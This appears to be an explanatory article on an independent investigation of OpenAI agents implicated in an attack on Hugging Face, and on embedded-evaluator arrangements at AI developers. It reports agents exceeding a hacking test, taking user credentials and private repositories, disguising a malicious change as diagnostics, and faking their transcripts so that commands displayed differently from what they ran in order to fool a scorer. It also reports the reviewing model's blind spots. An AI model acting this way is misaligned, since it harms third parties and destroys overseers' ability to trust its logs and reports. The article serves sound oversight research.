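OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Nine days later it agreed terms with three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR had received only grouped results in Anthropic's pilot, but this time its staff could read the text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report for both groups, describes their access in detail. The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI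 and spent six.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | Text a model could process per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million tokens |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million tokens |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million tokens |

The 1.2 million entries amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split most files into many pieces. The transcripts were much longer and included the agents' unedited reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If they averaged 2 million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 45 years to read them all.

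The investigators therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model for most of the reading. They took no payment but accepted free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000. That is 400 times the credit Anthropic gave the Imperial College team, and few universities could have paid that much.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the report didn't disclose. They said there were none. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

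The redactions sometimes prevent readers from checking the investigators' work. For example, the investigators estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their workspaces reset, but OpenAI redacted part of their method to protect its intellectual property.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and check key findings. Work for a company's lawyers is often legally confidential, so the public may learn little from this kind of review even when the reviewer sees a lot.

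### What the investigators could not check

The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how that behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound.

These exclusions left OpenAI to report important parts of the story itself. In its technical report, the company says agents were already leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked the activity to a hacking test and an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

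Even within the agreed scope, the investigators could not query the model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also had to ask staff for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether that set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

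The company then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity. They could run this test because they had two records of the same events, which a researcher with a single set of chat logs would not have. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

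### The faked tool calls

The extra time also led to a finding about the logs themselves. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a harmless command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Someone who saw only the actions might have mistaken this for a fault. The agent's reasoning shows that it was testing a way to run one command while its transcript displayed another, and that it was pleased with the result.

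Wijk and colleagues found fakes of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would check their transcripts for cheating. An earlier search for deception missed the fakes, and the investigators found them only on their third visit.

The fakes that were found were all small, obvious tests, but others may have gone undetected because a skilful fake might leave no trace in the transcript. When an agent has a motive to alter its log, the log is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Investigators should also ask for records that the agent cannot reach, such as network traffic stored on a separate machine.

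### Tools for searching transcripts

Docent, from the AI research non-profit Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, can make long transcripts easier to search. An investigator might use them to look for agents that tampered with their own records, for example. Both tools store each run as a series of messages and tool calls, with details such as the model, the task and the score.

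1. She uses the stored details to select the runs she wants, such as all the hacking tests from one week.
2. She writes a question in ordinary English, such as "Did the agent try to change the record of its actions?" In Inspect Scout she can also search for an exact word or pattern, which is cheaper but misses agents that used different words.
3. A language model reads the transcripts, in sections if they are long, and gives an answer with an explanation and references to particular passages. Docent can also group similar findings.
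4. She opens the passages and checks whether they support the answer.
5. She labels some transcripts herself, compares her labels with the model's, and rewrites the question if they disagree too often.

A reader can easily catch false alarms by checking the references, but can't use them to find cases the model missed. Suppose 100 of 1,300 transcripts contain tampering, and the model flags 120, 80 of them correctly. Reading the flagged passages would expose the 40 mistakes. The 20 missed cases would be among the other 1,180 transcripts, and a random sample of 50 of those would include none of them about 42% of the time.

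The Hugging Face investigators had models build some of their reading tools. They also used a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to run 12 searches across all the transcripts, asking it to list relevant entries, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5. One search was for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack. Only three to six of the ten examples it returned were real, and none of those agents had tried to warn anyone.

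The model also overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. It wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the material from several searches.

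GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's machines could avoid that problem, though it might be less capable.

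### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

OpenAI had already given outside evaluators limited access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how one researcher each from METR and Redwood studied OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, a stricter rule than in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says it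 has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR's six staff can use internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

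Other evaluators get less access. Reuters reported that Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

METR can examine what Claude does when Anthropic's staff use it, but the ban on customer data prevents METR from reading the logs of an agent working for a bank or a hospital. Those agents may encounter instructions and incentives to misbehave that no internal test includes.

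OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they may get access to unfinished models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will also see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but it needs some unflagged logs too, to measure what the monitors missed. Searching logs for specific signs can leave out a lot, as it did in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI selected the first transcripts for signs of the break-in.

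Apollo plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

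Several critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors may speak freely only to approved staff and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

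Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledges METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The criticism of the word "employee" is fair, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without clearing it first. But the agreements still give outsiders more information than published test results would.

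### The case for staying permanently

According to The Decoder, METR argued after the Hugging Face attack that developers should log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Evaluators already inside a company could start at once, without negotiating what they may see while the company is trying to limit the damage.

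They could also ask for better records before an incident. The Hugging Face transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, mostly from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. Somebody whose job was to look for odd behaviour might also have taken the June message board more seriously. OpenAI says some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

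Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR depends on developers' goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators who spend years in the same office as the people they assess may find it even harder to criticise them. A regulator could reduce both pressures by choosing the evaluators and moving them between companies.

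Developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. Contracts can forbid this, but evaluators will still remember how the developer trains its models. The dispute is hard to resolve because the same details may be a valuable secret and important evidence about a risk.

Agent logs need tight security as well. OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, so carelessly copying the logs could harm people who had no part in the test. A developer can cancel exposed passwords before it shares a log, but another company's private code would remain sensitive. Keeping the logs on the developer's own machines would help, but the developer could then in principle watch what investigators search for, unless the agreement forbids it and someone else can check that the developer complies.
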